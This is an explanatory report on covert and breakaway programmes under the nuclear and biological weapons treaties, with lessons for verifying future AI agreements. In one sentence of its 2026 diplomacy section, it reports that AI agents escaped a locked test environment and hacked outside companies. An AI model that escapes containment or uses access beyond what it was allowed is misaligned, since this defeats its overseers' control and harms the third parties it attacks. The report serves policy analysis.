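# Breakaway programmes under nuclear and biological weapons treaties, and what they teach about AI

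## What is a breakaway programme, and why does it worry people who design AI agreements?

A breakaway programme is a state's effort to build a technology it has agreed not to build. The state may stay in the agreement and work in secret, which is also called a covert programme. Or it may leave the agreement and build in the open. The known cases come mostly from nuclear and biological weapons. Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors, North Korea announced it was leaving the nuclear treaty and later tested a bomb, and the Soviet Union developed biological weapons while belonging to a treaty that banned them.

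This history worries people who draft AI agreements because governments may one day agree to keep AI below some dangerous level of ability, and one of them may then exceed that limit in secret or withdraw from the agreement. No state has done this, because no known treaty yet limits the most capable AI models. Anything written about breakaway from an AI treaty is therefore still forecast, estimate or analogy.

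### Three routes

A state that has promised not to build something can build it at a secret site, divert material or machines from a permitted site, or withdraw from the agreement and then build it as fast as possible.

A secret facility is one that the state never declares, so the hard part for inspectors is learning that it exists. When they measure material at the declared sites, they may find that it matches the state's records, because the forbidden work happens elsewhere.

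Diversion starts from legal activity. It is possible because much of the equipment is dual use, meaning that it has both peaceful and military uses, so possession alone does not prove intent. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. A state may divert a little at a time and hope that nobody notices. It may also use its permitted facilities to reach the forbidden capability openly or quickly, which specialists call breakout. Breakout time is how long a state would need to get enough material for one weapon after deciding to break out. For AI, it would be how long a state would need to get a working model of the forbidden kind after making that decision.

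Open withdrawal needs no concealment. The state gives notice, leaves, and keeps the plants, stocks and trained staff that it gathered as a member.

Verification means any method that gives parties justified confidence that others are keeping an agreement. Careful measurement can help a good deal against diversion, but a hidden plant may be discovered only because someone reveals it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security treaties, recounts how an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Once a state has announced that it is leaving a treaty, detection matters less than how, and how quickly, other governments respond.

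### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The main nuclear agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, or NPT. Its text, which the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) publishes on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make nuclear weapons, acquire them or seek help in making them.

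In return, Article IV affirms the other members' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), credits much of the treaty's success to this bargain. Panda thinks a similar bargain over AI would be hard to find between states that have it, states that nearly have it and states that do not.

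Article III addresses cheating by requiring each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. These are the declarations, measurements and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They cover all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, and their stated aim is to prevent its "diversion" to weapons. The agency cannot punish anyone. According to Wasil and colleagues, its inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council. The Council may then impose sanctions or take military action.

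Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides, by its own judgement alone, that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are.

Articles IV and X together leave an obvious gap, because a member may lawfully build plants that bring it close to a weapon, under inspection the whole time, and then give notice that it is withdrawing. The three-month notice period is plenty of warning if the state still needs two years to produce the material, but very little use if it needs only three weeks. This is one reason nuclear diplomats argue so much about breakout time.

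### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, and it now has 189 parties. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The convention also forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire them, and it allows no group of members to have them.

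The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Members agree to consult one another about problems, and a member that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Five states hold a veto there, and one of them, the Soviet Union, turned out to be the convention's most serious violator. As under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may also withdraw if they decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests.

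Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because the ban depends on purpose. A member may keep dangerous microbes and toxins for medicine or protection, and breaks its promise only when the types and quantities have no peaceful justification, so finding a deadly microbe in a freezer does not by itself prove a violation. Governments also wanted to protect secrets. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed verification scheme out of concern for proprietary information. Comparing the two treaties, they conclude that any AI agreement will probably need strong verification as its foundation. That is reasonable, though the Iranian case shows that a programme can go undetected for years even under a treaty with inspectors.

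### Why the worry grows as others comply

One more nuclear arsenal changes the balance only a little if twenty rival states already have the bomb, but a secret arsenal gives its owner a monopoly if no other state has one. The gain from cheating can therefore grow as a treaty succeeds, and it is greatest for a state whose rivals all comply.

Even a government with no wish to cheat has to ask whether its neighbour will, and it may keep a stock of material or a trained team as insurance. To the neighbour, those precautions look like preparations to cheat. Verification therefore serves both to catch violators and to let honest states stop insuring themselves against one another. The advantage a violator would gain depends on whether other states could catch up in time and on what they would do to it.

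The same logic already shapes the argument about slowing AI. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, yet each has a reason to defect.

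Breaking away from an agreement may bring an even larger advantage with AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei heads Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, so he has inside knowledge of the evidence but also a stake in how people read it. If his claim is right, a hidden project that continued while everyone else paused might widen its lead rather than just keep it.

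### What an AI agreement would limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers make such a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it gets good at predicting text and carrying out tasks. A training run can take months and needs many thousands of specialised chips, linked in warehouses called data centres. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Researchers can measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia.

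AI training runs have grown very fast. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030. A run that large would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

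This is why most proposals start from compute. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few firms can make them. Belfield noted that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Regulators would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but they use the size of the training run as a stand-in because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. In 2024, a common threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ operations used in training. Belfield conceded that the approach would lose much of its appeal if better algorithms cut the compute that a dangerous model needs, or if developers learned to spread one training run over many distant sites.

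One detailed draft comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) deals with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. People could keep using current AI applications. The coalition would also restrict dangerous AI research, but the nuclear model is less helpful there because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips.

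Other designers would add a joint AI laboratory that several states own or oversee. The laboratory is exclusive if the agreement bans frontier work everywhere else.

All three routes have plausible counterparts under such a treaty. A state might run an unregistered data centre, or use a registered one for an undeclared training run. It might also announce its withdrawal and take over every chip in its territory.

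The nuclear comparison is disputed. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable stressed that private firms with commercial aims drive most AI research, whereas states have controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Panda adds that physics largely determines how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, while nobody can say what the equivalent amount of compute is. Panda also writes that AI may never have an event like Hiroshima that makes its arrival unmistakable.

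### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Governments often discussed AI in 2026 but made very few binding commitments. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios listed the incident among the reasons for the growing interest in a slowdown.

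"Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they wanted the ability to slow this research but were not yet asking anyone to use it.

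In September Amodei went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei's essay also urged Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

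The two governments still kept talking. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, they held their first AI dialogue that month while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At a later summit, they agreed on a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel. A few days after the summit, Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary and domestic (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

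*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a second essay published in November, outlined American legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. It called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. This is the same fear of a lone violator, used here to argue against stopping at all.

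The same month, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It covers the use of AI but not its development, so a state could comply fully and still train any model it liked. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends that American officials use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures before there is any limit to verify.

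## Which states ran secret nuclear programmes, and how were they found?

The IAEA has inspected members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since the 1970s, but at least five members still ran covert nuclear programmes. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them as Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. The programmes ran for about three to twenty years before outsiders exposed them. Inspectors' own measurements provided the first firm evidence only in North Korea.

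| State | Joined the treaty | Secret work began | Exposed | Years hidden | What first exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1969 | about 1981 | 1991 | about 10 | Defeat in war, a defector and the inspections that followed |
| North Korea (plutonium) | 1985 | about 1989 | 1992 | about 3 | Inspectors' measurements |
| North Korea (uranium) | 1985 | late 1990s | 2002 | about 5 | US intelligence |
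| Libya | 1975 | early 1980s | 2003 | about 20 | Western intelligence and an intercepted shipment |
| Syria | 1969 | about 2001 | 2007 | about 6 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran | 1970 | 1985 | 2002 | about 17 | An exiled opposition group |

The starting dates are approximate, since research can turn into weapons work by degrees.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that getting nuclear material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation. Inspectors therefore concentrate on this material, working from each state's own list of what it has. They measure what is on the list, check the layout of the buildings, and leave cameras and seals behind. This works well for everything on the list, but a state can leave material off it.

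### Iraq

Iraq built a civilian nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-supplied reactor there before it started running. Historians still argue over whether Iraq wanted that reactor for weapons, but soon after the raid Saddam Hussein's government began a secret effort to enrich uranium.

Iraq's civilian programme served as cover because it gave the country a reason to train physicists and import equipment. Later the government ran much of the weapons work through an office called Petrochemical Project 3. Estimates of the programme's size vary widely, but most are of several thousand staff and several billion dollars. IAEA inspectors came to Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel, and always found it there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were doing undeclared work in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had no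 routine right to enter.

Iraq's secret programme was exposed only because of a war over something else. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost to an American-led coalition early the next year. The ceasefire terms required it to give up its weapons programmes and gave international inspectors far wider powers than they had ever had. Iraq's first declaration left out the enrichment effort. Then an Iraqi engineer defected and described it, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while guards fired into the air. That September another team found papers on weapon design, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them taking the papers away.

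Iraq spent ten years on secret plants, but they made only a few grams of weapons-grade uranium. Its fastest way to a bomb in 1990 was still to divert research reactor fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied and the IAEA was inspecting. After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash plan to seize that fuel for a single weapon. CSIS credits Iraq with a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and cites experts who thought a first test might have been less than a year away. This account makes it easy to overstate how close Iraq came to a bomb, because the 36 kg was the reactor fuel and the short estimates depend on the crash plan working. Inspectors also later judged that the design was unfinished.

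### What Iraq changed

Before Iraq's secret programme was discovered, the IAEA checked whether each state's declaration was correct, meaning that the declared material was present and in peaceful use. Afterwards it also had to check whether the declaration was complete, meaning that the state had no undeclared material or plants. According to CSIS, the agency's board confirmed between 1991 and 1993 that inspectors had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material.

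In principle they already had some power to do so. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" of a place that the state had not declared, but such a request came close to a public accusation, and the agency had hardly ever made one. To fix this, its board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, which a state may sign on top of its ordinary safeguards agreement. A state that signs must declare much more, including related research, factories that make enrichment equipment and the buildings around its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit many of these places at short notice and take samples. Baker stresses that the protocol makes it much easier politically to inspect a suspect site, because a visit no longer implies that the state is accused of cheating.

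Inspectors still need to know where to look, and their own information is limited. National intelligence agencies have spies and satellites, but they send inspectors tips only when they choose to.

Baker finds that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, while safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol have had no known major failure. That is encouraging, though some failures may remain undiscovered. CSIS counts 133 countries that have concluded a protocol, but Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the wider powers apply only in states that consent to them. A government planning a covert programme has an obvious reason to refuse, so part of the protocol's good record may come from the kind of state that signs it. A refusal does at least help inspectors and intelligence agencies decide where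 to pay attention.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but did not sign its safeguards agreement until January 1992, although the treaty allows only eighteen months. In the meantime it ran a reactor at Yongbyon, which it said was an experiment in producing electricity. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, builds up in reactor fuel, and a state that wants it has to separate it from the fuel. Outsiders have no reliable figures for what the programme cost or how many people worked on it.

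In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the site, and laboratory analysis showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over about three years, so it had made more than it admitted. The samples couldn't show how much more, and American intelligence later guessed that it might be enough for one or two bombs. The United States also gave the IAEA satellite photographs of two places that looked like undeclared waste stores. The agency asked for a special inspection of them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

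North Korea suspended that withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, and the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States froze the work at Yongbyon. By the late 1990s North Korea had begun a second covert programme, this time using uranium. American officials confronted it about this programme in October 2002, relying largely on intelligence about its purchases abroad. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

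In *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, Peh and Park (2026) argue that it makes more sense to judge the treaty and the IAEA by whether they expose violators, since they cannot punish them. They describe three stages of detection. Screening means judging which states are likely to cheat, monitoring means collecting data about them, and verification means following up whatever doesn't fit. Most people call North Korea a failure of the treaty because a member ended up with nuclear weapons, but Peh and Park consider it a success because inspectors documented the violation and gave other governments solid grounds for acting. They think the real failure was Iraq, where inspectors saw nothing.

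They have a good case about North Korea's plutonium, because in 1992 inspectors needed only a few samples to contradict the government's account of its past. Inspectors in Iraq had never managed anything like that. Their case is weaker for North Korea's uranium programme, which inspectors did not find. Allison and Herzog view even the plutonium episode less favourably, and treat it as evidence of how hard it is to verify that a declaration is accurate and complete. Inspectors could prove that North Korea's declaration was false, but they could not work out what it should have said.

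### Libya

Libya's programme lasted longest and achieved least. Libya joined the treaty in 1975, and from the early 1980s its scientists did secret experiments with imported uranium, some of them at Tajura, a Soviet-supplied research centre that the IAEA regularly inspected. In the mid-1990s Muammar Gaddafi's government started buying enrichment equipment from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen European designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Estimates of what Libya paid the network start at about 100 million dollars. Its main problem was that it had few people who could assemble or run the machines, and inspectors later found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

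By October 2003, American and British intelligence had been watching Khan's network for several years. That month they arranged for a German-owned ship bound for Libya to divert to an Italian port, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts. Libya had been talking secretly with London and Washington since March, and in December it announced that it was giving up the programme. People still disagree about whether the seizure forced Gaddafi to give it up or only hurried a decision he had nearly made. About twenty years of inspections had not revealed the programme. Its weak point was the supply chain, because a state that has to buy its programme abroad relies on every supplier, shipper and middleman to keep it secret.

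### Syria

In about 2001 Syria began building a reactor at Al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates. American officials later said that North Korea had helped. Syria had a small declared research programme elsewhere, but it kept Al-Kibar secret instead of claiming a civilian purpose for it. From above, the reactor hall looked like an ordinary industrial building. The project's cost and the number of people who worked on it remain unknown.

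Early in 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building in Syria, and Israel bombed the building that September. Syria denied that it had been a reactor, cleared the rubble and put up a new building. When IAEA inspectors visited the site in June 2008 they found particles of processed uranium, and three years later the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

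CSIS says that the IAEA "largely missed" Al-Kibar and cites it as an example of what can go wrong in a country without an Additional Protocol. Safeguards also have trouble detecting a project that has not yet used nuclear material, because they work mainly by tracking it. The Al-Kibar reactor had not started, so there was no spent fuel to measure and no plutonium to account for.

### Iran

Iran revived its nuclear programme in 1985, during its war with Iraq, and bought centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987. It used a real civilian nuclear power effort as cover, and still says that producing power was its only aim. One secret workshop in Tehran was disguised as a clock factory. Nobody has published firm figures for staff or spending in the hidden years, but the underground plant Iran was building at Natanz had room for about 50,000 centrifuges.

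IAEA inspectors reached Iran's plant at Natanz in February 2003, six months after an exiled opposition group revealed it. Building the plant in secret was not clearly a breach, because Iran's safeguards agreement required it to report a new facility only six months before nuclear material arrived there. But Iran had also breached the agreement by importing uranium in 1991 without declaring it and using some of it to test centrifuges. The inspectors uncovered this themselves through documents, interviews and samples. Paula DeSutter, then the American official responsible for verification, is quoted by CSIS as saying that the world "knew little about Iran's vast secret nuclear program" until the exiles' disclosure and the IAEA reports that followed.

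According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, American officials and the IAEA believe that Iran had a programme to design a warhead for its Shahab-3 missile and halted it in late 2003. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second hidden enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only a few days earlier.

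Iran kept enriching uranium after 2003, mostly in plants that inspectors could visit. Allison and Herzog, borrowing terms from the political scientist Vipin Narang, call this approach "hedging". A hedger develops the technical ability to make a weapon under the legal cover of a civilian programme, but puts off deciding whether to make one. A "hider" works on a weapon in secret, and a "sprinter" openly builds one as fast as it can. States can switch strategies, and Narang expects a hider that fears exposure to start sprinting. Inspectors may know exactly where a hedger's plants are and still have very little time to react if it decides to build a weapon.

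### Breakout time

Governments quantify this danger by estimating breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough material for one weapon. The IAEA defines enough material as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is an amount that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 (Goldston, 2026, *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*).

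Uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share. Fuel for power stations usually contains less than 5 per cent, some research reactors use 20 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent is done by the time it reaches 20 per cent. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 per cent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 140. Removing another 105 leaves 7 in 35, or 20 per cent. To get from there to 90 per cent, the plant has to remove only about 27 more. The effort is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed, so published estimates are a little less lopsided. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, puts the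 effort needed to reach 5 per cent at 70 per cent of the total. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives about 90 per cent for reaching the 20 per cent level. Goldston calculates that 99 per cent of the work is done once uranium reaches 60 per cent.

If a plant needs one year to make a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium, it needs less time when the state already has a large enough stock of partly enriched uranium. The time needed is proportional to the enrichment work that remains.

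| Starting level | Work already done | Work left | Time left for this plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | none | 100% | 1 year |
| 5% | about 70% | about 30% | about 16 weeks |
| 20% | about 90% | about 10% | about 5 weeks |
| 60% | about 99% | about 1% | about 4 days |

The one-year plant is a made-up example, and the percentages come from separate estimates that were rounded differently. But Iran followed much the same pattern.

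In 2015 Iran and six other governments signed a deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, that limited Iran's stock of uranium and the number of its centrifuges. Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium compound, enriched to 3.67 per cent, which contains at most 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the limits together were supposed to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. By March 2022 an American official was estimating breakout time at as little as one week. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought it was "probably less than one week".

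Returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time, because Iran's engineers had since learned to run better centrifuges. Negotiators can have machines dismantled and uranium shipped abroad, but they can't remove that experience.

Breakout time covers only the time a state needs to get the material for a bomb. The state must still turn that material into a working weapon. In 2022 American officials thought this would take Iran about another year, but in March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress it would take "several months". Iran could do some of that work while its plants were still enriching uranium. Breakout estimates also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants. For years American agencies thought it more likely that Iran would use secret ones, and a hidden plant might give no warning. One State Department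 official defended breakout time to the Congressional Research Service as a useful way to set goals for negotiations. That seems fair, as long as nobody treats it as a forecast of when a state will have a bomb.

Short breakout times also make a breakout harder for inspectors to catch. Under IAEA guidelines, they should normally verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). A state that needs less than a week to break out could start and finish between two monthly visits. However, the IAEA can visit more often and leave cameras running, and IAEA and American officials said for years that they were confident of catching an Iranian breakout in time.

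### What inspectors can see in Iran now

The latest IAEA report, from November 2026, still lists Iran's stock as 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said it could be enough for up to ten bombs, and Goldston counts nine. Iran also has 184 kg enriched to up to 20 per cent.

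These figures are the IAEA's calculation of Iran's stock just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have been unable to check the stock since. Grossi thinks the uranium is still in the country. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that it was under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to dig it out. American and Iranian officials both say Iran has not resumed enrichment.

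Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites. They inspected the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent and was never the main concern. In November, Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack again. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the agency's board meeting by accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

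Inspectors have never inspected Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying that it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a network of tunnels.

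Inspectors lost sight of Iran's centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021, before the war, and Goldston thinks it credible that Iran has since hidden some machines at an unknown site. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence of secret enrichment. Both may be right. If inspectors returned and found less uranium than the records show, they would struggle to tell whether bombs had destroyed or buried the rest, or Iran had moved it. The United States has offered up to 20 million dollars for information about the programme, which suggests that it still has a good deal of faith in informers.

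### How unusual are these cases?

Five detailed stories of cheating can make it look like the normal behaviour of treaty members, and it isn't. The standard history of who tried to get the bomb is Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, which covers the whole period since the late 1930s. Bleek found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one and 10 had acquired weapons that they could deliver. (The summary of Bleek on the co-publisher's website gives 16 for the middle figure.)

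In Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which relies on Bleek's data, a country "considers" nuclear weapons if its leaders explore the idea, or improve the country's ability to make them, without setting up a dedicated programme. It "pursues" them if it has an active programme, including one that aims only to be able to build a bomb at short notice. It "possesses" them once it has a nuclear explosive it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one.

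Of the 31 countries, 14 never got beyond exploring the bomb, 7 launched programmes but never acquired a weapon, and 10 succeeded. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, which leaves today's nine nuclear powers and 22 countries that looked into the bomb and do not have one now. According to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*, almost all of the 22 have stopped, and only Iran has recently pursued the bomb and only Syria has recently considered it. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt were among those that gave up voluntarily, while others, including Iraq, Libya, South Korea and Syria, stopped under diplomatic or military pressure, according to a 2017 paper from Brookings, another Washington think tank.

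Those totals include the first nuclear powers and countries that never joined the treaty, such as India, Israel and Pakistan, so they do not show how often members cheat. Brookings counted 190 parties to the treaty in 2017, or 185 without the five nuclear-weapon states. Five known covert programmes among roughly 185 states is a little under 3 per cent, and only North Korea went on to build a bomb. Including lesser breaches, such as undeclared laboratory experiments, would raise the share somewhat.

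It is harder to say how much of this is due to the treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and far fewer did. But sceptics, whose case CSIS sets out, argue that states join the treaty because they don't want the bomb anyway. If so, a low rate of cheating shows only that most members have no wish to cheat. Many also lack the industry to build a bomb. CSIS says that dozens of states could build one, and a fair test would look at how many of those were tempted but held back, which nobody can observe directly. CSIS still concludes that the treaty has probably made the bomb harder to get and cheating easier to stop. That seems right, though the 3 per cent figure cannot prove it.

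Another problem with the figure is that it counts only programmes that somebody discovered. A state that hid its work and then quietly dropped it would appear in the data as an honest member. The "years hidden" in the table at the start of this section also come only from discovered programmes, so they may understate how long the typical covert programme lasts. Luck also played a part in discovery. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, inspectors might well have kept checking the fuel at Tuwaitha and finding everything in order.

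South Africa built a complete nuclear arsenal in secret. It had not joined the treaty at the time, so it broke no promise. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since the 1970s, but the world learned that South Africa had built six bombs only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that it had already dismantled them. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang calls South Africa "really the only hider that got out of the barn", a count that depends on de Klerk's disclosure.

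## How was the ban on biological weapons broken?

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it on the day it opened for signature, in April 1972. It then spent nearly two decades building the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments did not grasp the size of the programme until senior scientists defected. Iraq and South Africa also ran much smaller biological weapons programmes.

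### Biopreparat

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. The convention obliged it to stop, but the government expanded the work instead, and some of its officials assumed that the United States was cheating too. Within about two years of signing, the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat produced real medicines, so it had a legitimate reason to hire microbiologists, buy fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) and build laboratories for dangerous diseases.

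*Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*, counts five military institutes and 47 sites outside the armed forces. The main research centres were in Moscow, Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Six other towns, one of them in Kazakhstan, had standby factories.

About 70,000 people worked on the programme. Biopreparat employed some 40,000 of them, including about 9,000 scientists and engineers. The defence ministry had about 15,000, and the agriculture ministry had about 10,000 working on diseases of crops and livestock. These estimates come from one defector, Kenneth Alibek, and Russia has never opened the records that could confirm them. Even half the total would be several times the staff of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

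According to defectors, Soviet military scientists studied about 50 diseases and made weapons from about a dozen. The standby factories were supposed to start production only on orders from Moscow, in preparation for war. By 1987 they could have made 200 kg of dried bacteria a week. A standby factory gives a government much of the benefit of a stockpile but leaves less evidence, rather like an enrichment plant that could produce bomb material within a few weeks.

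### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Starting in April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A military biological institute in the city had accidentally released spores into the air, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

The meat story was clever because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, and animals in the area had died of it. The KGB, the Soviet security service, removed the hospital records. American officials publicly questioned the explanation in 1980, but in 1988 Soviet doctors toured the United States to defend it, and some respected Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

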